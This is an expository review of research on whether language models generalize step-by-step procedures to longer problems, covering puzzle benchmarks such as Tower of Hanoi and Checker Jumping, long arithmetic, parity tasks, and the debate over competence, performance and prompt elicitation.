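| 5 | 31 | 94% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 78% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 60% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 36% | 0.6% |

Still, a constant error rate per move doesn't fit all the results. Claude was nearly perfect on five disks, so it made almost no mistakes in 31 moves. With eight disks, its first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50, far too early for such a low error rate. Claude also failed before move 50 on a puzzle with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 on one with ten. As with the parity strings of Anil and colleagues, a larger problem apparently made even the early steps less reliable.

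The number of moves also doesn't explain why the models did worse on some puzzles than on others. Claude failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and could make a mistake as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few examples of this puzzle in training because it is rare on the web. That would support the view that the models rely on surface patterns, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it is true.

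In their most discussed test, Shojaee and colleagues included pseudocode for solving the puzzle in the prompts for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it, and they concluded that the models had trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. Tower of Hanoi gives better evidence for this because its pseudocode determines every move, though a model that follows it literally has to keep track of many unfinished subproblems. A model that follows the Checker Jumping pseudocode still has to search, trying possible moves in turn and backtracking from dead ends.

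### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments' design had caused much of the collapse. The clearest error was that the original study counted River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat as failures, although they have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in a revised version and pointed out that accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

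Lawsen's second objection was that the solutions were too long to write. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks or slightly more. The revised study therefore drops puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the collapse came at around eight disks, where the full solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models stop before they reach the limit, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That could explain incomplete lists of moves, but not illegal moves a fifth of the way through.

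In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer did not fully explain the failures. Two copies of the model in dialogue did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

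Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got quite different results on River Crossing when they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably brought 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger boat makes the puzzle easy at any size, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model only has to repeat the same two crossings, so the length of the solution was no obstacle.

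Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of the 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The models could evidently state the algorithm. But a computer would run the program, so this result does not show whether the models could carry out the steps in writing. The algorithm is also so well known that a model could have memorized the program.

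### Which moves go wrong

In most of these tests, larger puzzles also needed more moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separated puzzle size from the number of moves by always using ten disks and asking for only the first few moves, the first few dozen, or more. The disks had random labels, so a memorized list of moves would not help. Accuracy fell as the number of moves rose, following the curve that the paper's model predicts if small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that the collapse is not a failure of reasoning.

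Checker Jumping gave a different picture. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, put the best strategy in the prompt and had a program send the model one position at a time. The model returned the next move and the new position, without seeing any earlier moves. To remove random slips, the program repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead. In a second version, when the first answers disagreed, the model wrote out eight moves at a time, and the program compared such plans from neighbouring positions. These are the success rates of GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning effort:

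| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move at a time, with voting | With eight-move plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

The model failed with 15 checkers but succeeded with 16, which length can't explain. Pushkin and Abbé found that it made almost no errors in most positions but was wrong more than half the time in a few. Majority voting can't correct the errors in those few positions, because the wrong move wins the vote. Different models failed in mostly different positions, so the difficulty was not in the puzzle itself.

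Neither interpretation of written steps predicts this very well. Voting would have removed random slips in a sound procedure, while a model that had only learned what short solutions look like should not have managed 288 moves. The pattern suggests a procedure that is wrong in a few cases, and larger puzzles may contain more positions where those cases arise. In Tower of Hanoi the errors were spread more evenly. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step, low enough for voting to remove the errors. In both puzzles, though, the program kept the state between moves, so these figures overstate what the models could do in one continuous solution.

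*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the puzzle tests to nine tasks, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again fell abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than half, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Utsho and colleagues expected accuracy to decline gradually if a model follows an algorithm and abruptly if it matches patterns. But occasional slips also cause an abrupt decline under the compounding formula, which they include in the paper. Their grading program also rejected any answer in the wrong format, so some answers counted as failures may have been correct.

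Worked examples had helped GPT-4 stack blocks mainly when the stacks were short, but newer models have made clear progress. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on block-stacking problems, often with the help of written reasoning.

### Sums of a thousand digits

Arithmetic allows the most direct comparison with the early scratchpads. *Sketchpad*, a paper from November 2026, tested 11 models on 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the general models, solved 217 of them. It got every product right, although multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 one-digit multiplications. In 2023, GPT-4 solved only 4% of four-digit multiplications, which take 16.

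All three of the model's mistakes were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. There were 20 sums of each length, with 26,000 columns of digits in total, so the model got about one sum wrong for every 8,700 columns. The wrong answers were complete, well within the token limit and in the same form as the right ones, so a reader could not have spotted them without redoing the sums.

Only the paper's own small model solved all 220 problems. It was designed so that a finite number of checks covers every possible input. According to *Sketchpad*, no finite test can give that guarantee for a chain of thought, where each step may read all the steps before it. A high score on long sums is therefore only an estimate of how reliable a model that reasons this way is.

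### Successes with code and with unknown training

The most impressive long tasks of 2026 generally involve tools, but a model that can do a task with a tool may not be able to do it in written steps. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) let two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, run code for one step of a deep symbolic calculation. It then disabled code for the next step but left the earlier work in view. Accuracy on that step was between 0% and 0.4%, about the same as guessing, and further attempts did not raise it.

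METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. These are largely software tasks, in which a model can run its code and see what fails. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), from OpenAI, includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One false step would make the proof fail, so current models can produce long chains of correct steps. But a proof checker can also point out errors along the way, and early scratchpads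 had no such check.

None of these successes demonstrates length generalization in the strict sense, because companies don't publish how long their training problems are. Reward training adds to the uncertainty, because a program can generate and grade sums of any length with very little computation. GPT-6.1 Sol may have been trained on 1,000-digit sums, in which case the test fell within its training range. The time a person needs for a task also doesn't measure how far its steps go beyond those in a model's training.

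### Experiments with known training lengths

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters to control what the models had seen, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. Applying the first and then the second to ABCD gives NOPQ and then OPQN. The models learned to write each intermediate string before the answer.

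After training only on four-letter strings, the models failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of operations also failed when that number changed. Models trained to apply two operations in one order were then tested on the reverse order. They wrote the intermediate string for the familiar order every time, which was wrong for the task, but their final answers were right because both orders give the same result. Zhao and colleagues conclude that what looks like reasoning in such cases can merely reflect patterns in the training data.

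Training on a single length is an extreme case, however, and in "What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?" even counting failed to extend to longer sequences under that condition. Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Their theorem says, leaving out a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows, that

test error ≤ training error + 2B × D,

where B is the largest possible error and D measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If all training strings have four letters and all test strings have five, D is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. The error can never exceed B anyway, so for new lengths the theorem allows any result from perfect accuracy to complete failure.

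Writing out steps can even make a model worse on longer problems, depending on the task. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan fine-tuned models to judge whether statements of logic are true in *Boule or Baguette?* (2026). Some models wrote a proof in Lean first, and others answered directly. The models were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs. The researchers distinguished a task's breadth, the number of different statements of a given size it contains, from its depth, the number of steps a proof takes.

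The models that wrote proofs usually did better than those that answered directly on broad tasks with fairly short proofs, but worse on narrow tasks. The deepest task used versions of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons). On this task, a model with 7 billion parameters was up to 50 percentage points less accurate when it wrote a proof than when it answered directly. The proof-writing models generally made fewer wrong judgments, but on deep problems they often didn't finish the proof and so gave no answer. Answering directly avoids that risk, and a shortcut may be enough to get the right answer on a narrow task.

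The models could not look for shorter proofs because they had learned to imitate a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends. A model trained by reward might find a more efficient method, and Tong and colleagues caution that their results don't fully describe such models.

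## Does failure on longer problems show that no algorithm was learned?

The case against a learned algorithm rests on a short argument:

1. A correct procedure for addition works on numbers of any length.
2. A model that has learned the procedure will therefore add long numbers correctly too.
3. Models that add short numbers correctly get long ones wrong.
4. So these models haven't learned the procedure.

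The addition method taught in school works on numbers of any length, and most language models from 2022 did fail on longer problems. The dispute is over whether a system that has learned a method will apply it correctly to every problem the method can solve.

In the introduction to their 2022 paper, Anil and colleagues wrote that GPT-3's arithmetic had improved with model size, but that greater size alone seemed unlikely to extend it to every length. They took this to imply that models "fail to learn the general algorithms" that would work at any length. Zhou, Nova and colleagues also treated length as a good indication of whether a model has learned an algorithm. They wrote that an algorithm doesn't depend on the particular input, so it still works on longer problems "when executed properly". Dziri and colleagues argued that errors on simple multi-step problems reflected deeper limits rather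 than incidental mistakes. In their view, models match fragments of calculations they have seen and don't necessarily develop systematic skills.

### Correct procedures that fail in practice

Addition works on numbers of any length, but any person or machine carrying it out has limited room. Zhou, Nova and colleagues had code-davinci-002 add several numbers in a row, or multiply by repeated addition, so that 3 × 7 became 7 + 7 + 7. Many solutions exceeded the model's 8,000-token limit. The researchers then kept only the last completed step, put it after the original prompt and question, and let the model continue. It solved a significant portion of the unfinished problems this way. Each written step contained everything the next one needed, so on those problems the model first failed because it ran out of room, not because it lacked the procedure.

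Slips are another ordinary cause of failure on longer problems. A model that gets 5% of its steps wrong almost never finishes a 100-step problem correctly, and we would say that a person with that error rate knows the method but is careless. Most adults who learned long multiplication at school, however, would get at least some products of two five-digit numbers right, whereas GPT-4 scored close to zero on the most complex multiplications, even with worked scratchpads in its prompt. If GPT-4 did know the method, it carried it out far less reliably than people do.

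A low score doesn't show whether a model made mistakes in carrying out a procedure or had no procedure, but where the errors occur can help. Anil and colleagues saw that their fine-tuned models made mistakes early in long parity problems, and inferred that the models had not learned a way of directing attention that carries over to longer strings. That claim is narrower than the one in their introduction, because a model might have learned what to do with the next bit but be unable to find it.

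### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished knowing how to do something from doing it correctly. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's idealized knowledge of the language, from performance, the speaker's use of it under real constraints. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restated the distinction in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* so that it doesn't presuppose human knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

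Performance can differ from competence in either direction. A student can do well on a test by cheating, or know the material and fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models almost always doubt that a good score shows competence but accept a bad score as proof that it is missing.

Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models on one kind of longer problem, sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where the verb has to agree with a distant subject. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, including on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

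A more direct counterexample to the argument about algorithms comes from Nanda and colleagues (2022), who trained small transformers to add numbers modulo a fixed number. The networks first memorized answers and later formed a circuit, a group of connected parts, that computed the sum in a general way. For a while both were present, and the memorized answers kept scores on new problems low until training removed them. The experiment shows that a network can have learned an algorithm without reliably using it, but it doesn't show that this happens with longer problems, because the inputs were all the same size.

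It is harder to decide which failures to excuse. According to Millière and Rathkopf, a failure doesn't count against a competence if its cause lies in parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds. Running out of room meets this condition, since a short sum never fills the available text. But a model has to find the right digits in short sums too, so by their criterion the failures to locate symbols that Anil, Qian and others documented would count as gaps in the competence for long addition.

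A defender of the models could argue that they failed because of a separate difficulty, as in a dispute that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that models that solved letter puzzles in the normal alphabet did worse with a shuffled one, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly and which has nothing to do with analogy. This reply is plausible for analogies but less so for addition, because keeping one's place in the columns is much of the method.

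Some researchers doubt that the distinction between competence and performance is useful for AI models at all. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) calls this a matter of debate and proposes making the distinction measurable by defining competence as the information in the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, and performance as what it writes in response to a prompt. The two sometimes differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a model that couldn't answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format, although the probabilities it gave to the possible answers showed the relevant understanding.

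In a LessWrong thread, *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, a user tested GPT-3 on strings of digits, spaced so that each digit was a separate token. The model mostly copied the previous line and gave 0 and 1 roughly equal probabilities, so it had not computed an answer that a better question could bring out. Yet prompted models later solved much longer parity problems when they wrote out the steps. The probability of a final answer measures only what a model can compute before it starts writing, so it would miss an ability that depends on written steps.

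*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also questions whether linguists can learn anything about human competence from language models. The models are trained on what people actually wrote, mistakes included, so they are primarily models of performance. Whether they also reveal competence depends on contested assumptions about how closely performance and competence are related. This applies only partly to arithmetic, because the scratchpads in the fine-tuning experiments came from programs that made no mistakes.

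The distinction could also make any claim of competence impossible to disprove, because one can always blame a failure on less than ideal conditions. In Qian and colleagues' tutor experiment, the models handled every length tested when they had a cursor to keep the place and a program to add the digits. If those conditions count as ideal, they show only that the models can repeat a short loop of commands, which hardly anyone would call knowing how to add.

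### A different procedure, or part of the right one

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a model lacks the general procedure for addition. The model may have learned a more limited one. A 64-bit processor adds whole numbers of up to 64 binary digits in a single operation and gives wrong results for larger sums, but it still has a method for adding. Similarly, a network that counts the 1s in a string and looks up whether the count is odd has a method that works for a certain range of counts.

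The processor, however, applies the same rule to every digit, so a designer could extend it to a 65th digit by repeating part of the circuit. The network can't be extended this way because it has learned a separate answer for each count. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a giant table of memorized sums would not amount to competence at addition, because it couldn't be applied to new cases. They think a general method would, even if it barely resembled the human one. The network's method of counting falls between the two, because it works on strings the network has never seen but its last part is a table.

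To add numbers longer than 64 bits on a 64-bit processor, programmers write a loop that adds one block of digits at a time and passes on the carry. The processor performs each addition, and the loop controls which block comes next and when to stop. A language model can lack either the ability to perform the steps or the ability to control them. T5 lacked the control when it added five pairs of digits correctly but stopped before adding the sixth.

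In an informal test, GPT-4 correctly multiplied a four-digit number, although the worked examples in its prompt used numbers of at most three digits. *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023), a post by a contributor called Bob on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes the prompt, which also included the full multiplication table. The method splits both numbers into hundreds, tens and units, multiplies every part of one by every part of the other, and adds up the products one at a time. GPT-4 used it to multiply 423 by 567, which takes nine products, and got the correct answer, 239,841. The four-digit problem it solved was 2,357 times 15.

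With two four-digit numbers, GPT-4 still followed the plan, splitting the numbers and calculating the 16 products correctly, but it could not add the products up. This is a handful of trials by one person, but it fits badly with Dziri and colleagues' view that models can do single steps and fail to combine them. The format may have contributed to the failure, because each line repeats all the numbers still to be added. That means writing 45 numbers in total for nine products and 136 for 16. Copying was also the most common source of error in Zhou, Nova and colleagues' long additions.

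An explanation in the prompt can supply a rule for repeating a step, even when the examples never repeat it. For multiplication, Zhou, Nova and colleagues had the model break long numbers into groups of at most three digits. The examples never split a number more than once, but the prompt also explained the general rule in words, and the model split longer numbers several times. If it had only imitated the form of the examples, it should have stopped after one split.

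### What success on longer problems proves

Success on longer problems doesn't prove that a model learned an algorithm, either. Anil and colleagues described their best result, on the coin stories, as template matching rather than a learned algorithm. Once the model had the template, its remaining task was "filling in the content" of each step. They claim that such templates extend to arbitrary lengths, but the longest stories had 20 flips.

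A template and an algorithm give different results when a problem breaks a regularity that the template relies on. If researchers had tested GPT-3 only on random numbers, for example, it would have appeared to have a general method of copying. Its failures on long rows of identical digits showed that it had none. Researchers therefore learn more from longer problems chosen to defeat a particular shortcut, such as ones with a carry through every column, than from problems that are merely longer.

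Millière and Rathkopf conclude that "both successes and failures offer only defeasible evidence", meaning evidence that further findings can overturn. Success is still the stronger evidence, because a single correct 100-digit sum is very unlikely to be luck, while a single wrong one could have many causes. Success on long problems therefore shows that a model has some method that works for those cases, but not how far the method extends.

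### Changing the rules, checking the steps and looking inside

One more direct test of whether a model learned the procedure is to change the rule and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it. When Zhou, Nova and colleagues put false digits into every step of their worked additions, accuracy fell to nearly zero, which suggests that the model relied on the examples. But addition is so common on the web that the model might still have learned most of the method from its general training.

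In April 2023 Thomas Miconi tried to exclude this by inventing an operation that no web page could have explained. It goes through two numbers from left to right and multiplies the digits in the same place. The last digit of each product goes into the result. If the product's tens digit is odd, a carry switches from 0 to 1 or back, and if the carry is 1 at the end, the result gets an extra 1. For 821 and 763 it works like this:

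| Digits | Product | Written down | Carry afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 56 | 6 | 1, because 5 is odd |
| 2 and 6 | 12 | 2 | 0, because 1 is odd |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 0, because the tens digit is 0 |

Miconi wrote a prompt with four worked examples of an operation on numbers of up to four digits, modelled on Zhou, Nova and colleagues' prompt for addition. Miconi reported that a version of GPT-3.5 could then perform the operation on larger numbers than any in the prompt, and concluded that such models don't merely apply patterns stored in training.

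The design is good, but the evidence is limited because Miconi gives no accuracy figures. Two of the four examples also contain errors. One has 1 × 3 = 4 and arrives at 624, and the other copies 862 as 8, 6, 3. If the model nevertheless gave correct answers, it must have filled in the steps from its own knowledge of multiplication and taken only their order and the odd carry from the prompt. That would still be a new procedure assembled from familiar parts, which is also how people learn new procedures.

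A second kind of test checks whether correct answers come with correct steps. They always did in Zhou, Nova and colleagues' additions, but seldom did in Dziri and colleagues' larger multiplications. A mismatch is stronger evidence that a model didn't use its steps than a match is that it did, because a model could write correct steps and still get its answer some other way. To rule that out, researchers can change a step the model has written and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

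Millière and Rathkopf consider inspecting the network the most direct way to find out whether a failure reflects missing competence. They cite Zhong and colleagues (2023), who found that a network trained on modular addition can contain several circuits for the same task, which may interfere with each other. If one circuit is general and another only approximate, the network contains the algorithm but doesn't always use it to produce its answers. Whether it has learned the algorithm then depends on whether "learned" means containing the algorithm or consistently using it.

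Researchers who inspect a large network can find what looks like a meaningful circuit even if it contributes little to the output. They therefore have to intervene on the circuit and measure the effect, as Li and colleagues did for state tracking. Dziri and colleagues could not do this with GPT-3 and GPT-4 because they had no access to the models' internal activity.

### Whether to blame the prompt

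Many people who experimented with these models in 2023 concluded from failures only that a particular prompt had not worked. This is the elicitation reading. For example, the title of Bob's post originally also said that ChatGPT could not do four-digit multiplication, until Bob realized that the test had shown "just that my prompt doesn't do it".

The best published support for this reading is that the same model's score on SCAN rose from 16.2% to 99.7% with a different prompt. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model couldn't combine the meanings of the words.

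Another LessWrong thread, *GPT-4 Multiplication Competition* (April 2023), applied the idea to arithmetic. According to the post, GPT-4 understood Karatsuba multiplication, a fast method that breaks a large product into smaller ones, and could reliably multiply two-digit numbers, but "hasn't connected those dots". The competition was to find the shortest prompt that got the model to multiply six-digit numbers with more than 75% accuracy. On this view, GPT-4 knew the method and could do the steps, but failed because nothing prompted it to combine them.

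Some on the forum disagreed. *Language and Capabilities*, a post from a 2023 training programme for AI safety researchers, concluded that GPT-4 could do mathematics because it had learned patterns tied to particular tokens, including rules of thumb for certain digits, but had not fully learned the general pattern behind them. A commenter thought this agreed with research in which multiplication accuracy fell rapidly once the computation graph was unfamiliar. Gallagher cautiously defended the same position in 2024, saying that it was unclear whether such models think, but that they were often "just" matching patterns, and doing so fuzzily.

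A commenter on Bob's post described having ChatGPT write its own instructions for multiplying four-digit numbers, follow them, check the result against a calculator's and revise the instructions after each mistake. ChatGPT was right more often than not but never became reliable. Another commenter thought the attempt was misguided because a model told to execute an algorithm would still only predict likely words. But predicting likely words doesn't rule out executing an algorithm. If the most likely next line is always the correct next step, a model that predicts it is executing the algorithm. The experiments were meant to find out whether models do this.

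A third reader compared the search for better prompts to tuning settings by trial and error. The comparison points to the main limit of the elicitation reading, which is that a person who keeps rewriting a prompt until it works may be putting the missing procedure into it. The blog post *Detailed Scratchpad Prompting* describes getting GPT-4 to add large numbers very accurately by teaching it as one would a first grader, with a prompt that begins by numbering the digits. The post's subtitle calls language models interpreters, after the programs that run other programs line by line, and an interpreter can run an addition program without containing one.

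With such a prompt, the model can carry out a procedure that someone else has spelled out, even on numbers longer than those in the examples. Zhou, Nova and colleagues set out to teach an algorithm, so this was the result that mattered to them. Anil and colleagues asked a different question, which this result doesn't answer: whether a model works out the general procedure for itself from short problems. A model could follow a procedure it is given and still be unable to work it out from examples.

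A prompt can supply more or less of the procedure, which is why the competition asked for the shortest prompt that worked. If naming a method is enough, the model must already have the rest of the procedure, but most of it comes from the prompt's author when the prompt has to derive every carry and specify which digit comes next. Nobody can try every prompt, so failures can never fully rule out a shorter one that would work.

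The elicitation reading explains less about the failures of fine-tuned models. Anil and colleagues' parity data contained a million examples, all in the same format as the test, so the models almost certainly understood the question. The nearest equivalent to a bad prompt is a bad format for the training examples. Labeling the bits later made longer parity problems solvable, but only for new models trained with those labels.
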